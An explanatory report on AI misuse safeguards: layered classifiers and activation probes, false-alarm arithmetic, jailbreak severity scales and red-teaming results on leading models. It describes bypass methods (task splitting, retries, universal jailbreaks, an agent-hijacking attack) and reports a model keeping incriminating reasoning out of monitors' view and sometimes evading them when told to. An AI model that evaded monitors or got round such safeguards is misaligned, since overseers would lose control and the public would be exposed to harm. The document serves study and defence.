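Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, which overstates the improvement. In their own comparison, the older design's rate was only 0.073%, so most of the apparent drop did not come from the new design. The cost saving is much more impressive. The new design adds around 1% to the cost of running a model, down from about 25% for the older one, so a developer can check every conversation and has little financial reason to do less.

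### OpenAI's design

OpenAI also runs a check that uses little compute followed by one that uses more, but its first check looks for topics. In every GPT-5.6 conversation, a fast classifier determines whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, the conversation goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model that OpenAI trained to apply its policies. The reasoner assigns the response to a threat category, if any applies, and blocks it if the risk is high. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) is probably describing this arrangement when it reports that a larger model reviews higher-risk conversations and can withhold a response.

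A student's virology homework would therefore go to the second check at OpenAI. Anthropic's probe should ideally let it pass, because the probe is meant to detect harm rather than subject matter.

Sol and Terra, the two more capable GPT-5.6 models, have an additional safeguard that resembles Anthropic's probe. An *activation classifier* monitors the model's internal state (its activations) as it writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines it, then either resumes or ends the answer. Activations differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and adjust a classifier for each one.

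OpenAI says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. That number is hard to interpret as a measure of safety because "potentially harmful" activity includes much legitimate work. OpenAI acknowledges that the stricter settings can hinder harmless users.

OpenAI strengthened GPT-6 Astra's refusal training so that it holds up better over long tasks. The company also monitors all external use in which the model operates tools, mainly to catch the model misbehaving on its own initiative. *Path to Astra* describes monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. But some of the monitors rely on the reasoning a model writes before acting, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

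### Which cyber requests Fable 5 blocks

When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 in July 2026, it published a list of what the cyber classifiers are supposed to block. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories.

| Category | Example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block it every time |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit for a penetration test | Block it until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
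| Low-risk dual use | Listing the services that a company exposes to the internet | Allow many of these requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Fixing a flaw that somebody has already identified | Allow it, with occasional mistakes |

Some prohibited activities also have defensive uses. For instance, security teams regularly practise evading their own defences. Anthropic still prohibits such work where it thinks attackers gain far more from the model's help than defenders do.

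In the high-risk category, a legitimate request and a criminal one can be word for word the same. They differ in who is asking and whether the target's owner has agreed, and even a better classifier could not establish either from the text. Anthropic connects this category to trusted access because it needs reliable information about the user.

Anthropic treats a request to find a software flaw as low-risk if other widely available models can find the flaw, and as high-risk if only Fable 5 can. Anthropic thinks defenders benefit from help with the low-risk requests. This is a sensible way to measure what an attacker gains, but the rule is awkward to apply because nobody can be sure how obscure a flaw is before the model has found it. The boundary also moves whenever a competitor releases a better model.

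#### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block not only requests that look dangerous but also a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the *safety margin*. Some dangerous requests would otherwise get through because they look safe enough. Since a request has to look very clearly safe to pass, the classifiers also block a lot of low-risk work and even some benign work.

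The margin also limits what a weak jailbreak can achieve. A user who gets slightly past the classifier's boundary gets answers to requests that Anthropic blocked only as a precaution. To get something dangerous, the user has to get past the whole margin.

Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. This helps explain why up to 5% of Fable 5 sessions switched to another model, while the classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested refused 0.05% of requests. The two figures are not directly comparable, since a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects, but the gap is too large for these differences to explain much of it.

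### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when few sessions are malicious. Suppose a model handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are malicious, and the classifier catches 99% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 99 malicious sessions and 49,995 harmless ones. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real ones.

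- Of the 100 malicious sessions, the classifier flags 99 and misses 1.
- Of the 999,900 harmless sessions, it flags 49,995.
- There are 50,094 alarms in total, and 99 of them, or about 1 in 500, are real.

A developer in this position cannot treat an alarm as evidence of bad intent. If it banned everyone who set one off, it would ban about 500 innocent users for each malicious one. Having people read 50,000 conversations would also be too expensive. The developer can use a mild response, such as passing the request to a weaker model, because that does little harm when the alarm is false.

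Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last malicious session. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.05% of harmless sessions, it would raise about 500 false alarms alongside the 99 real ones. About one alarm in six would be real, and a small team could read them all. But a classifier usually achieves such a low rate by covering a narrow subject or leaving a small safety margin, and both let more borderline requests through.

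Another solution is to look for repeated alarms. False alarms are not random, however, and a toxicologist may set one off every day because of her job. If they were random, with a 5% chance in each session, an honest user would be extremely unlikely to set off five in a row. A developer can therefore learn much more from repeated alarms when it also knows the user's occupation.

### Why Anthropic stores traffic for 30 days

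A developer can only look for patterns across conversations if it keeps them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts. Each task may look harmless. An attacker could ask about a piece of software on Monday, a network setting on Tuesday and a script on Thursday, using a different account each time. An automated system that checked each conversation separately and then immediately deleted it could not connect the requests.

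Stolen accounts are another reason. Anthropic has seen people misuse its business customers' login details, and it says that such theft is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. A thief using a bank's login details benefits from the bank's good reputation, so the clearest warning may be that the account suddenly does something new.

But the requirement was a problem for banks, hospitals and law firms, which often have strict rules about who may hold their data. Less than three months after the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search it for signs of serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff review them.

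Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the models that need extra safeguards, still set a default minimum retention period of 30 days in November 2026 for every Fable and Mythos model from Fable 5 to Mythos 5.2. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* is therefore only partly right to present the change as a reversal. Anthropic deletes the data after the retention period unless it is investigating a safety problem or the law requires it to keep them. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models without having their data stored, but only for their own internal business. The real-time classifiers still check their traffic.

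The compromise works well against a thief or a rogue employee, since the customer wants to catch them too. It would work less well against a malicious customer, because the warnings would go to that customer. Anthropic's choice of eligible customers therefore matters more than it did when the company held the data itself. OpenAI has announced its own system, Private Safety Processing, which it says monitors for misuse without retaining prompts and answers.

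### When the layers fail together

Defence in depth helps only if the layers miss different requests. Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of these requests get past both. If they miss exactly the same requests, 10% get through, the same as with one safeguard.

OpenAI's published figures allow a rough test of whether checks on the prompt and on the model's answer fail independently. OpenAI ran its GPT-5.6 monitoring system on difficult examples that experts had reviewed, and reported the share that the system caught from the prompt, from the answer, and overall. The last column below shows the calculated overall share if the two checks failed independently, assuming that the system catches an example when either check does.

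| Domain | Caught from the prompt | Caught from the answer | Caught overall | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

In both domains, the system missed about four times as many examples as it would have if the two checks had failed independently. In biology, the prompt check still helped, catching about half of the examples that the answer check missed. In cybersecurity, it caught only about 1 in 25 such examples, so it added very little on this set. One likely reason for the overlap is that both checks apply the same policy. If the policy is vague about some kind of request, both will probably get it wrong. OpenAI chose hard cases for this test, and the overlap may be smaller in ordinary traffic.

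Sharma and colleagues had better results when they added safeguards one at a time and tested them on prompts from people who had tried to jailbreak their prototype. About 16% of these attempts succeeded against a model with no safeguards. This figure is low probably because many testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the filters. Refusal training reduced it to 14%, then an input classifier to 2%, and then an output classifier to 0.5%. The output classifier stopped three quarters of the attempts that had got past the other safeguards. Refusal training contributed little here, but the testers had designed their prompts to get past it, so it would presumably work better against someone who simply asked.

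Developers can try to combine safeguards with different weaknesses, so that one may stop an attack that another misses. OpenAI trains its models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe, which reads the model's internal activations, and found that it agreed with a classifier less often about which jailbreak attempts were harmful than two classifiers agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, even though the probe adds almost no computation. The probe presumably detects something in the activations that isn't obvious from the text. But the researchers trained it on examples from the same constitution, the written rules the classifier is based on, and used another classifier to label them, so a gap in the rules would probably affect both the probe and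 the classifier.

Account reviews are probably more independent of the real-time classifiers, because they use information the classifiers lack, such as what the user did last week. A person can evade the reviews by opening a new account, but this doesn't affect the classifiers.

The same reasoning applies to repeated requests. OpenAI expects a serious cyberattack to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model, which gives the safeguards many chances to stop it. In another hypothetical example, an attacker needs 50 answers and has a 90% chance of getting each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker gets all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because the outcomes are no longer independent.

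## Why can the safeguards be bypassed, and how is the severity of a bypass judged?

Attackers deliberately look for the safeguard mistakes that were treated as accidents in the examples above, and several features of the problem make these mistakes easier to find.

### Why safeguards give way

Developers want to stop people with bad intentions, but a classifier's only input is text, and a penetration tester and a criminal may send the same text. The developer can block all such requests, including those from honest users, or allow some and accept that a few will come from criminals.

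Attackers can also split a large project into small tasks, most of which look harmless when a classifier checks them one at a time. This only helps so much, because someone has to know how to divide the project and combine the answers, which takes some of the expertise the model was meant to supply. And some steps, such as writing a working exploit, look dangerous on their own.

Safeguards can also be bypassed because the classifier is less capable than the model it guards. The classifier checks every request, so developers keep it small to save money, and it misreads some requests that the large model understands. Probes narrow this gap because they use the large model's own internal state. The large model's refusal training is another barrier, but attackers can get past it too. Kumari, in *Explained*, cites the AI company Ultralytics, which says attackers exploit the conflict between training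 a model to follow instructions and training it to refuse harmful ones.

Attackers can also try again. A model's answers vary somewhat at random, so a prompt that fails once may work later, and attackers can use each refusal to work out what to change. A safeguard that rarely fails on a single attempt therefore protects less than it appears to. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, the chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards in one attempt is 1.4%. If attempts were independent, somebody who made 50 of them would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, attackers can improve their odds by learning from failures, but the developer may close their accounts before they make 50 attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that chemical and biological safeguards weakened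 under sustained pressure in Gray Swan's tests.

Finally, a launch greatly increases the number of people attacking a model. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes an exercise in which red-teamers spent over 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts to get past Anthropic's defences. Gray Swan (2026) says its red-teaming community has more than 23,000 members. If each of them spent five minutes on a newly released model, their combined time would exceed that of the exercise. Nearly all of them would find nothing, but a single person who found a bypass could share it with the rest.

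Developers can also benefit from having many people test their safeguards. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The programme depends on researchers reporting what they find and on Anthropic acting on it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, published by AI Frontiers, describes this kind of reporting as broken across the industry.

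### A limit of principle or of present methods?

When Anthropic relaunched Fable 5, it wrote that it is "probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust" to jailbreaks. In a footnote, it compared jailbreaks to software vulnerabilities, which every program has, but said that vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch. One likely reason is that a programmer can correct the faulty line, whereas retraining a classifier to catch one technique also changes how it treats other requests, and the classifier may still miss variations of that technique.

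CNAS considers this a fundamental limit. A classifier learns from examples which requests to allow and which to block. Better examples make it more accurate, but no model generalises perfectly, so it will always misclassify some requests.

*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof extends Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The newsletter explains that this is because there are infinitely many ways to phrase a request, and finite rules cannot cover them all.

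That explanation is not enough by itself, because a single rule that blocks every message containing the word "virus" covers infinitely many messages. But this rule also blocks questions about flu and computer repair, and a rule precise enough to allow those questions will make mistakes elsewhere. A model that refused every request would be impossible to jailbreak. So any fundamental limit on robustness must apply to models that remain useful, and developers can make a model more robust by giving up some usefulness, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's safety margin.

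A proof that some bypass exists also doesn't show how long it would take to find, or whether the model's answer would be dangerous. Both depend on the methods in use at the time, which have changed. CNAS itself thinks that developers can harden a model enough to keep successful attacks to a minimum, and cites the exercise described above, in which the red-teamers found no universal jailbreak. But it also warns that researchers have since developed stronger attacks.

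Anthropic's statement is therefore probably right, but it does not excuse any particular failure. Some jailbreak will exist for every useful model, but the developer can still do a lot to determine whether finding it takes an afternoon or a year. Resilient Cyber adds that companies that let a model operate their systems also need hard limits on what it can do, because such filters only reduce the chance of harm. For example, a jailbroken model cannot transfer money if it has no access to the bank account.

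### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Besides narrow and universal jailbreaks, Anthropic recognises minor ones, which get answers only to requests inside the safety margin. It considers universal jailbreaks the most worrying. It rates most narrow harmful ones as low to moderate in severity, because the attacker can do little else with them. As of 30 June 2026, Anthropic considered all the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 minor and knew of no universal one.

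Other organizations define universal jailbreaks differently. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). CNAS sets no percentage, and its definition can extend across unrelated domains, such as hacking and chemical weapons. A technique that worked on 70% of harmful cyber requests would not be universal by FAR.AI's definition, but it would still be very useful to a criminal.

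Universal jailbreaks matter most when the harm takes many steps. Suppose an attacker needs 20 answers that the safeguards block, and finding a technique that gets past them takes 40 failed attempts. If every answer needs a new technique, the attacker fails 800 times. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker fails only 40 times, which gives the developer's monitoring a twentieth as many chances to notice. The attacker can also share the technique with other people, who may not fail at all. Even a technique that only just met FAR.AI's definition of a universal jailbreak would get about 15 of the 20 answers. Anthropic had universal jailbreaks in mind when it built its classifiers, and *Next generation constitutional classifiers* says the company was particularly interested in whether the classifiers could prevent them.

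CNAS adds depth, which is how well a jailbreak holds up over longer use. A jailbreak may work for a single question but fail in a longer conversation or during hours of autonomous work. This matters in cybersecurity, where an attacker may want the model to carry out the whole operation. A jailbreak that unblocks every topic, but only for one answer at a time, would be less useful for that than its breadth suggests.

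A measure of a jailbreak's severity should consider more than its breadth. If a narrow jailbreak gets a model to reveal an unknown flaw in software that millions of companies run, the attacker may need only that one answer.

### The two rating scales

The software industry rates the severity of flaws from 0 to 10 using a shared standard, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Jailbreaks had no equivalent in June 2026, when Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 was. Anthropic complained that there was no agreed standard to help developers decide what to fix first or governments decide when to act.

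In July, Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, released version 1.0 of a similar system, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), told Congress that its six member firms are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* gives the fullest account of the Forum's framework.

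Both scales have four components, which match closely.

| What the scale measures | Anthropic's draft CJS scale | Forum's framework 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| How much the attacker gains | *Capability gain.* Zero means nothing beyond existing tools. The top score, 4, means expert-level output or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused. | *Capability gain.* 0 means no improvement on existing models and tools. 3 means roughly the abilities of the model without safeguards. |
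| How widely the technique works | *Breadth.* Zero means it works on a single vulnerability. | *Capability scope.* 0 means one specific action or target. 3 means at least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation, with no redesign. |
| How easy it is to use | *Ease of weaponization.* Low if it takes skilled prompting and many retries, high if it works on the first or second try. | *Ease of deployment.* 0 means a highly knowledgeable person has to steer it. 3 means a novice can run an automated attack with little effort. |
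| How easy it is to obtain | *Discoverability.* Zero if it takes months of specialist work and/or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Full score if it is public. | *Ease of discovery.* 0 means it takes great expense, special access or special infrastructure. 3 means anyone can look it up. |

In Anthropic's draft, a reviewer scores each component and adds up the scores, and the total determines the level. If the capability gain is zero, the reviewer stops there and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Reviewers may never lower the calculated level, but they may raise it if they think it understates the danger, for example because the jailbreak has revealed a severe flaw in widely used software, will take a long time to fix, or becomes worse in combination with another jailbreak.

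Each CJS level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below, which helps justify adding the scores. If each point multiplies the risk, adding points is equivalent to multiplying the risks, as with logarithms. But unlike a product, a sum can be high even when one of its terms is zero, so a technique that gives attackers nothing could still score high because it is well known and easy to use. To prevent this, scoring ends if the gain is zero.

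It does not help with a gain slightly above zero, and here the Forum made its most important change. Its framework groups the first two components as severity and the last two as likelihood, and adds everything up to get a rating from low to critical. According to Tom's Hardware, capability gain also acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. Consider two invented jailbreaks with the Forum's scores from 0 to 3:

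- The first is on a public website and anyone can use it for all sorts of hacking, but it is only slightly better than existing tools. It scores 1 for gain and 3 for everything else, a total of 10.
- The second gives experts the full power of the unrestricted model, but only for one kind of task, and it is hard to find and use. It scores 3 for gain, 1 for scope, 1 for deployment and 0 for discovery, a total of 5.

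If the scores are simply added, the first case looks far worse than the second. A ceiling should limit the first case's rating, and a floor should set a minimum for the second. Anthropic's draft would have let reviewers raise the second rating at their discretion, but gave them no way to lower the first.

The ceiling is a good idea if the aim is to prevent catastrophes. It would be less suitable for a police force worried about ordinary cybercrime, because 100,000 amateurs who each gain a small advantage can do a lot of damage.

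Tom's Hardware finds the two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the second. It seems likely that Anthropic did, because it is a founding member of the Forum and announced in June that it was drafting a shared framework with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which are also members. Kumari reports that the Forum will test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks and has invited feedback until 21 December 2026. The Forum advises against relying on this version in the meantime.

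### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, software that many programs use to record what they do. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* estimates that a tenth of all digital assets were vulnerable when researchers discovered the flaw in November 2021. Attackers could use it to steal data, install ransomware or take over machines, and it has a CVSS severity score of 10, the maximum. Log4j's maintainers released a patch in December 2021.

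Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how its scale works. If someone had jailbroken an AI model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell, when no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been large, because the attacker would have had a way into a great many computers that was unknown to anyone else. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so a jailbreak that gets a model to find it today provides no capability gain and has a CJS level of zero.

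The model does the same thing in both cases. The jailbreak's rating falls from high to zero because the *baseline*, meaning what attackers can do without the jailbreak, has risen. The flaw's CVSS score is still 10 because it describes the flaw itself. A company that never installed the patch is still in serious danger, but the jailbreak does not add to that danger.

This is the right way to decide whether a particular safeguard is worth having. It also means a rating is valid only for the date it was made. The Forum's baseline also changes, and Tom's Hardware notes that a zero in 2026 will probably mean something different from a zero in 2028.

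### Who chooses the baseline?

Capability gain affects the final rating more than any other component, and it depends on what the reviewer compares the jailbreak with. Anthropic's draft mentions scanners, public exploit frameworks and other widely available AI models as comparisons, which leaves reviewers a lot of room for judgement.

Hindsight can make a weaker model look more useful to an attacker than it would be. A reviewer can show it the code in which the jailbroken model found a flaw, and see whether it finds the flaw too, but an attacker would not have known which code to look at. If the weaker model also raises 50 false alarms for each real flaw, an expert has to sort through them. Anthropic's draft lowers the score of a jailbreak whose outputs need this kind of sorting, and a fair comparison would count the same need against the weaker tools.

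It is also unclear whether the baseline includes jailbroken rival models. FAR.AI found that some leading models are far easier to jailbreak than others, and warned that an attacker refused by one model can simply move to the next. Leaving these models out of the baseline overstates what the attacker gained from a bypass. Including them reflects the attacker's options more accurately, but then the company with the worst safeguards lowers the severity ratings of other companies' failures, and developers benefit from a competitor's negligence.

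Open-weight models raise the same issue more permanently, because nobody can withdraw them once they are released. As they improve, jailbreaks of restricted models will tend to score lower, even if no developer has improved a safeguard and attackers have become more dangerous overall. People could easily mistake the falling ratings for progress. The meaning of the highest score for gain also changes over time. The Forum gives it to a jailbreak that restores roughly the abilities of the model without safeguards, and those abilities grow with each new model, so a 3 in 2028 may be much worse than a 3 in 2026.

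### Why the scales cover only cybersecurity

The immediate reason for the gap is probably that the dispute in June was about hacking, but a biological scale would also be harder to build. Lack of interest in biology is not the reason, since Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists several papers on biological risks, including a March 2025 set of reporting tiers for safety evaluations.

In cybersecurity, a reviewer can give the same code to several models and run any exploits they produce, getting results within hours without harming anyone. To measure how much a biology jailbreak helps, the reviewer would need people to attempt part of a weapons project with and without the model, as in Anthropic's small uplift trials. Such trials are too slow for deciding how urgently to fix a jailbreak. Publishing a severity rating could also show malicious readers which answers are worth getting.

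Anthropic's definition of gain would also need to change for biology, because its cyber scale gives the highest score to jailbreaks that help experts. In biology, helping a beginner make a known weapon is enough to cross OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1, so a scale that gave little weight to helping beginners would miss much of what those thresholds are meant to cover.

A scale can avoid these problems by measuring something easier, such as how much prohibited content the model produced. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes a jailbreak scale of this kind from the security group 0DIN, which does include chemical and biological threats. Each of its modules scores the amount of prohibited content from 0 to 100, and these scores feed into an overall rating from 0 to 10. A reviewer can calculate this quickly and needs no baseline. But a model could score highly without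 helping anyone, for example by repeating a passage available in any university library.

CNAS would have officials judge a jailbreak in any domain on four properties: universality, depth, "unlocks" (how dangerous the content is) and diffusion (how many people can get the technique). It offers no scores or formula, so two officials could easily disagree about the same jailbreak.

### Should developers grade their own failures?

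The developer is in the best position to make the first assessment of a bypass's severity, though it also has the most to lose from a high rating. It can run the model with the safeguards off to see what a complete bypass would give an attacker, and its records may show whether anyone has used the technique.

Whether a bypass counts as a jailbreak depends on the definition used. In one early case, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and published screenshots. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful assistance. That may have been a fair judgement of the screenshots, but under Anthropic's own classification, a technique that only reaches the safety margin also counts as a jailbreak, though a minor one.

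The rule against lowering a CJS level gives some protection against a developer that wants to play down a problem, but the developer can still assign low scores initially. Capability gain is the easiest component to argue about, and it can also end the scoring. Anthropic drafted the scale just after defending itself by arguing that weaker models could do what Amazon had made Fable 5 do. Comparing a jailbreak with other tools is sound in general, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in making that comparison decisive.

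The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that a severity scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility. It would prefer one run by an established security organisation, ideally OWASP, which is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's writer acknowledges that he is a founding member of that project. Representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are too, so moving the work there would reduce the companies' influence but not remove it.

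CNAS wants the government to rate jailbreaks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess its severity. The government would then base its response on their assessment, ranging from fixing the jailbreak to cutting off public access. This would take the rating away from the company whose safeguards failed. However, the agencies would have to be fairly independent of the officials who decide on restrictions, or the rating could become a justification for a decision those officials had already made.

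Private evaluators could do some of this work, but they may depend on the same companies for income. Gray Swan tests models privately for AI developers, but says it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps full control over the findings.

A jailbreak's severity score doesn't reflect where the model is running, no matter who assigns it. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is a nuisance in a customer service chatbot but an emergency in a model that controls a company's live systems. CVSS has the same limitation, and the newsletter cites research in which fixing flaws by CVSS severity alone worked no better than picking them at random. US federal agencies used CVSS scores to set repair deadlines for years, until the government's cybersecurity agency replaced them with a method based partly on whether attackers are using the flaw. Neither jailbreak scale includes that factor,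 although Anthropic has promised to start work on a fix immediately if, for instance, someone is using a jailbreak to do devastating damage to power grids or banks.

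## How fast, and at what cost, are safeguards broken after launch?

The common claim that somebody jailbreaks every new model within days of its launch is true if a single answer that the safeguards should have blocked counts as a jailbreak, and getting one takes less time than that. In a large public contest in November 2026, about three in every 1,000 attempts succeeded against even the most resistant model. Universal jailbreaks are harder to find. In July 2026, testers found hundreds of them in each of two leading models and none in two others.

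Most researchers measure how hard a jailbreak is to find by the effort it takes, in hours of expert work, money or number of attempts. They do this because a popular model attracts thousands of attackers on its first day, which makes the date of the first jailbreak a poor measure of difficulty.

### Anthropic's first public tests

In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described a test of a prototype of their Constitutional Classifiers. Over two months, 183 outsiders spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it. They knew the ten forbidden questions in advance and could earn up to $15,000 for a single technique that got detailed answers to all ten, but nobody found one. However, the prototype refused too much ordinary traffic for commercial use, so the result shows what a classifier can withstand when its developer puts little weight on false alarms.

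The following month, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version for a week. Participants had to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Four of the 339 succeeded on all eight, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

In the demonstration, the safeguards failed within a week, but the participants together spent about 3,700 hours trying to break them, roughly two years of full-time work for one person. A criminal working alone could not expect to do that much work in a week, but would not need to if the winner published the technique.

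### How many hours experts need

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures how long its own specialists take to break models' safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of work on more than 30 models. The specialists found weaknesses in every system they tested, but when they compared two models released six months apart, the better protected one took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of malicious request. According to UKTN (2025), the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours.

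Seven hours is a large improvement, but the evidence still suggests that a very skilled team could have found a universal jailbreak on launch day for models released up to October 2025. Few attackers are as skilled as the institute's staff, and a beginner might need weeks or never succeed.

The 40-fold figure also compares only two models, so it does not measure how fast the whole industry is improving. When the UK government announced the findings, it acknowledged that protection still varied between companies.

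These specialists report their findings to the developer, so a jailbreak may stop working before the public hears of it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes joint red-teaming of the company's safeguards against biological misuse, with rapid feedback so OpenAI could fix problems.

The same article shows that testers who stop too early can wrongly conclude that safeguards hold. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had early access to ChatGPT agent and later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws but at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. The attack would have let someone control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate its user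 on other websites. It threatened the agent's users and did not try to extract knowledge of weapons.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates robustness in dollars. The researchers ran the same attacks against four leading models through the developers' APIs, the interfaces that programmers use, and gave the models no tools. The results are as of mid-July 2026.

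The tests covered chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. The researchers used 72 harmful requests for each domain, half of them plainly malicious and half technical questions whose answers have little legitimate use. Outside specialists reviewed the technical questions.

FAR.AI's software combined publicly known techniques into 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500 from the same techniques. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers proceeded in stages:

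1. They tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept it for that model and domain if it worked on at least half of them.
2. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 other requests, again requiring success on half.
3. They ran the survivors on all 72 requests and counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75%.

The table shows how many attacks were universal in at least one domain.

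| Model | Of 1,000 random attacks | Of 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The red-teamer's expertise made a large difference against the two weak models but none against the two strong ones. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77% of those the red-teamer designed. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from about 2% to 46%. The red-teamer's attacks mostly exploited the same weak points as the random ones, but more effectively.

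These results count against the claim that every model falls within days. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.6 only on 9 July, so FAR.AI tested Sol very early. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks for two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Under random search, Grok 4.5 had more universal jailbreaks than its predecessor, Grok 4.3. A newer model isn't necessarily better protected, and in these tests the developer mattered more than the model's age.

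#### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 estimate assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so it is more useful for comparing models than as a measure of what a criminal would pay for a jailbreak. FAR.AI also says in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that anyone could find the building blocks of some successful attacks in about fifteen minutes of searching.

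The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit because the researchers found no universal jailbreak whose cost they could estimate. Further failed attacks would have raised that limit, so the gap between the strongest and weakest models could be much larger than the hundredfold one FAR.AI reports.

Universal jailbreaks may exist even though 1,000 random attacks produced none. By a standard statistical rule, zero successes in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. The software can produce more than 100 million different attacks, so as many as 300,000 of them might be universal jailbreaks.

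The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. These attacks are more expensive but often more powerful. A specialist at UK AISI would not work from a fixed list and might well have found something these tests missed.

FAR.AI's grading method also affects its results, especially in biology. An AI system based on GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each answer gave relevant, usable help. Five FAR.AI red-teamers, none of them judging as specialists in weapons or biology, checked its work on 600 answers, and it agreed with their final judgement on 89% of them. It wrongly reported a jailbreak in only 2.3% of the cases where there was none, but it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks overall and a third of those in biology.

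With that error rate, a biology jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67% on average and would not count as universal. The biology results may therefore overstate how well the safeguards work.

The published counts do not support the claim in FAR.AI's announcement that the $58 attack got harmful information from Grok 4.5 in "every domain we tested". Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, even with the expert-designed attacks, which had produced ten against Grok 4.3. xAI may have improved its biology safeguards, or the grading may have missed some successes. Grok 4.5 was weakest in the cyber domain, where FAR.AI put the cost at $24.

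### What happens after 50 attempts

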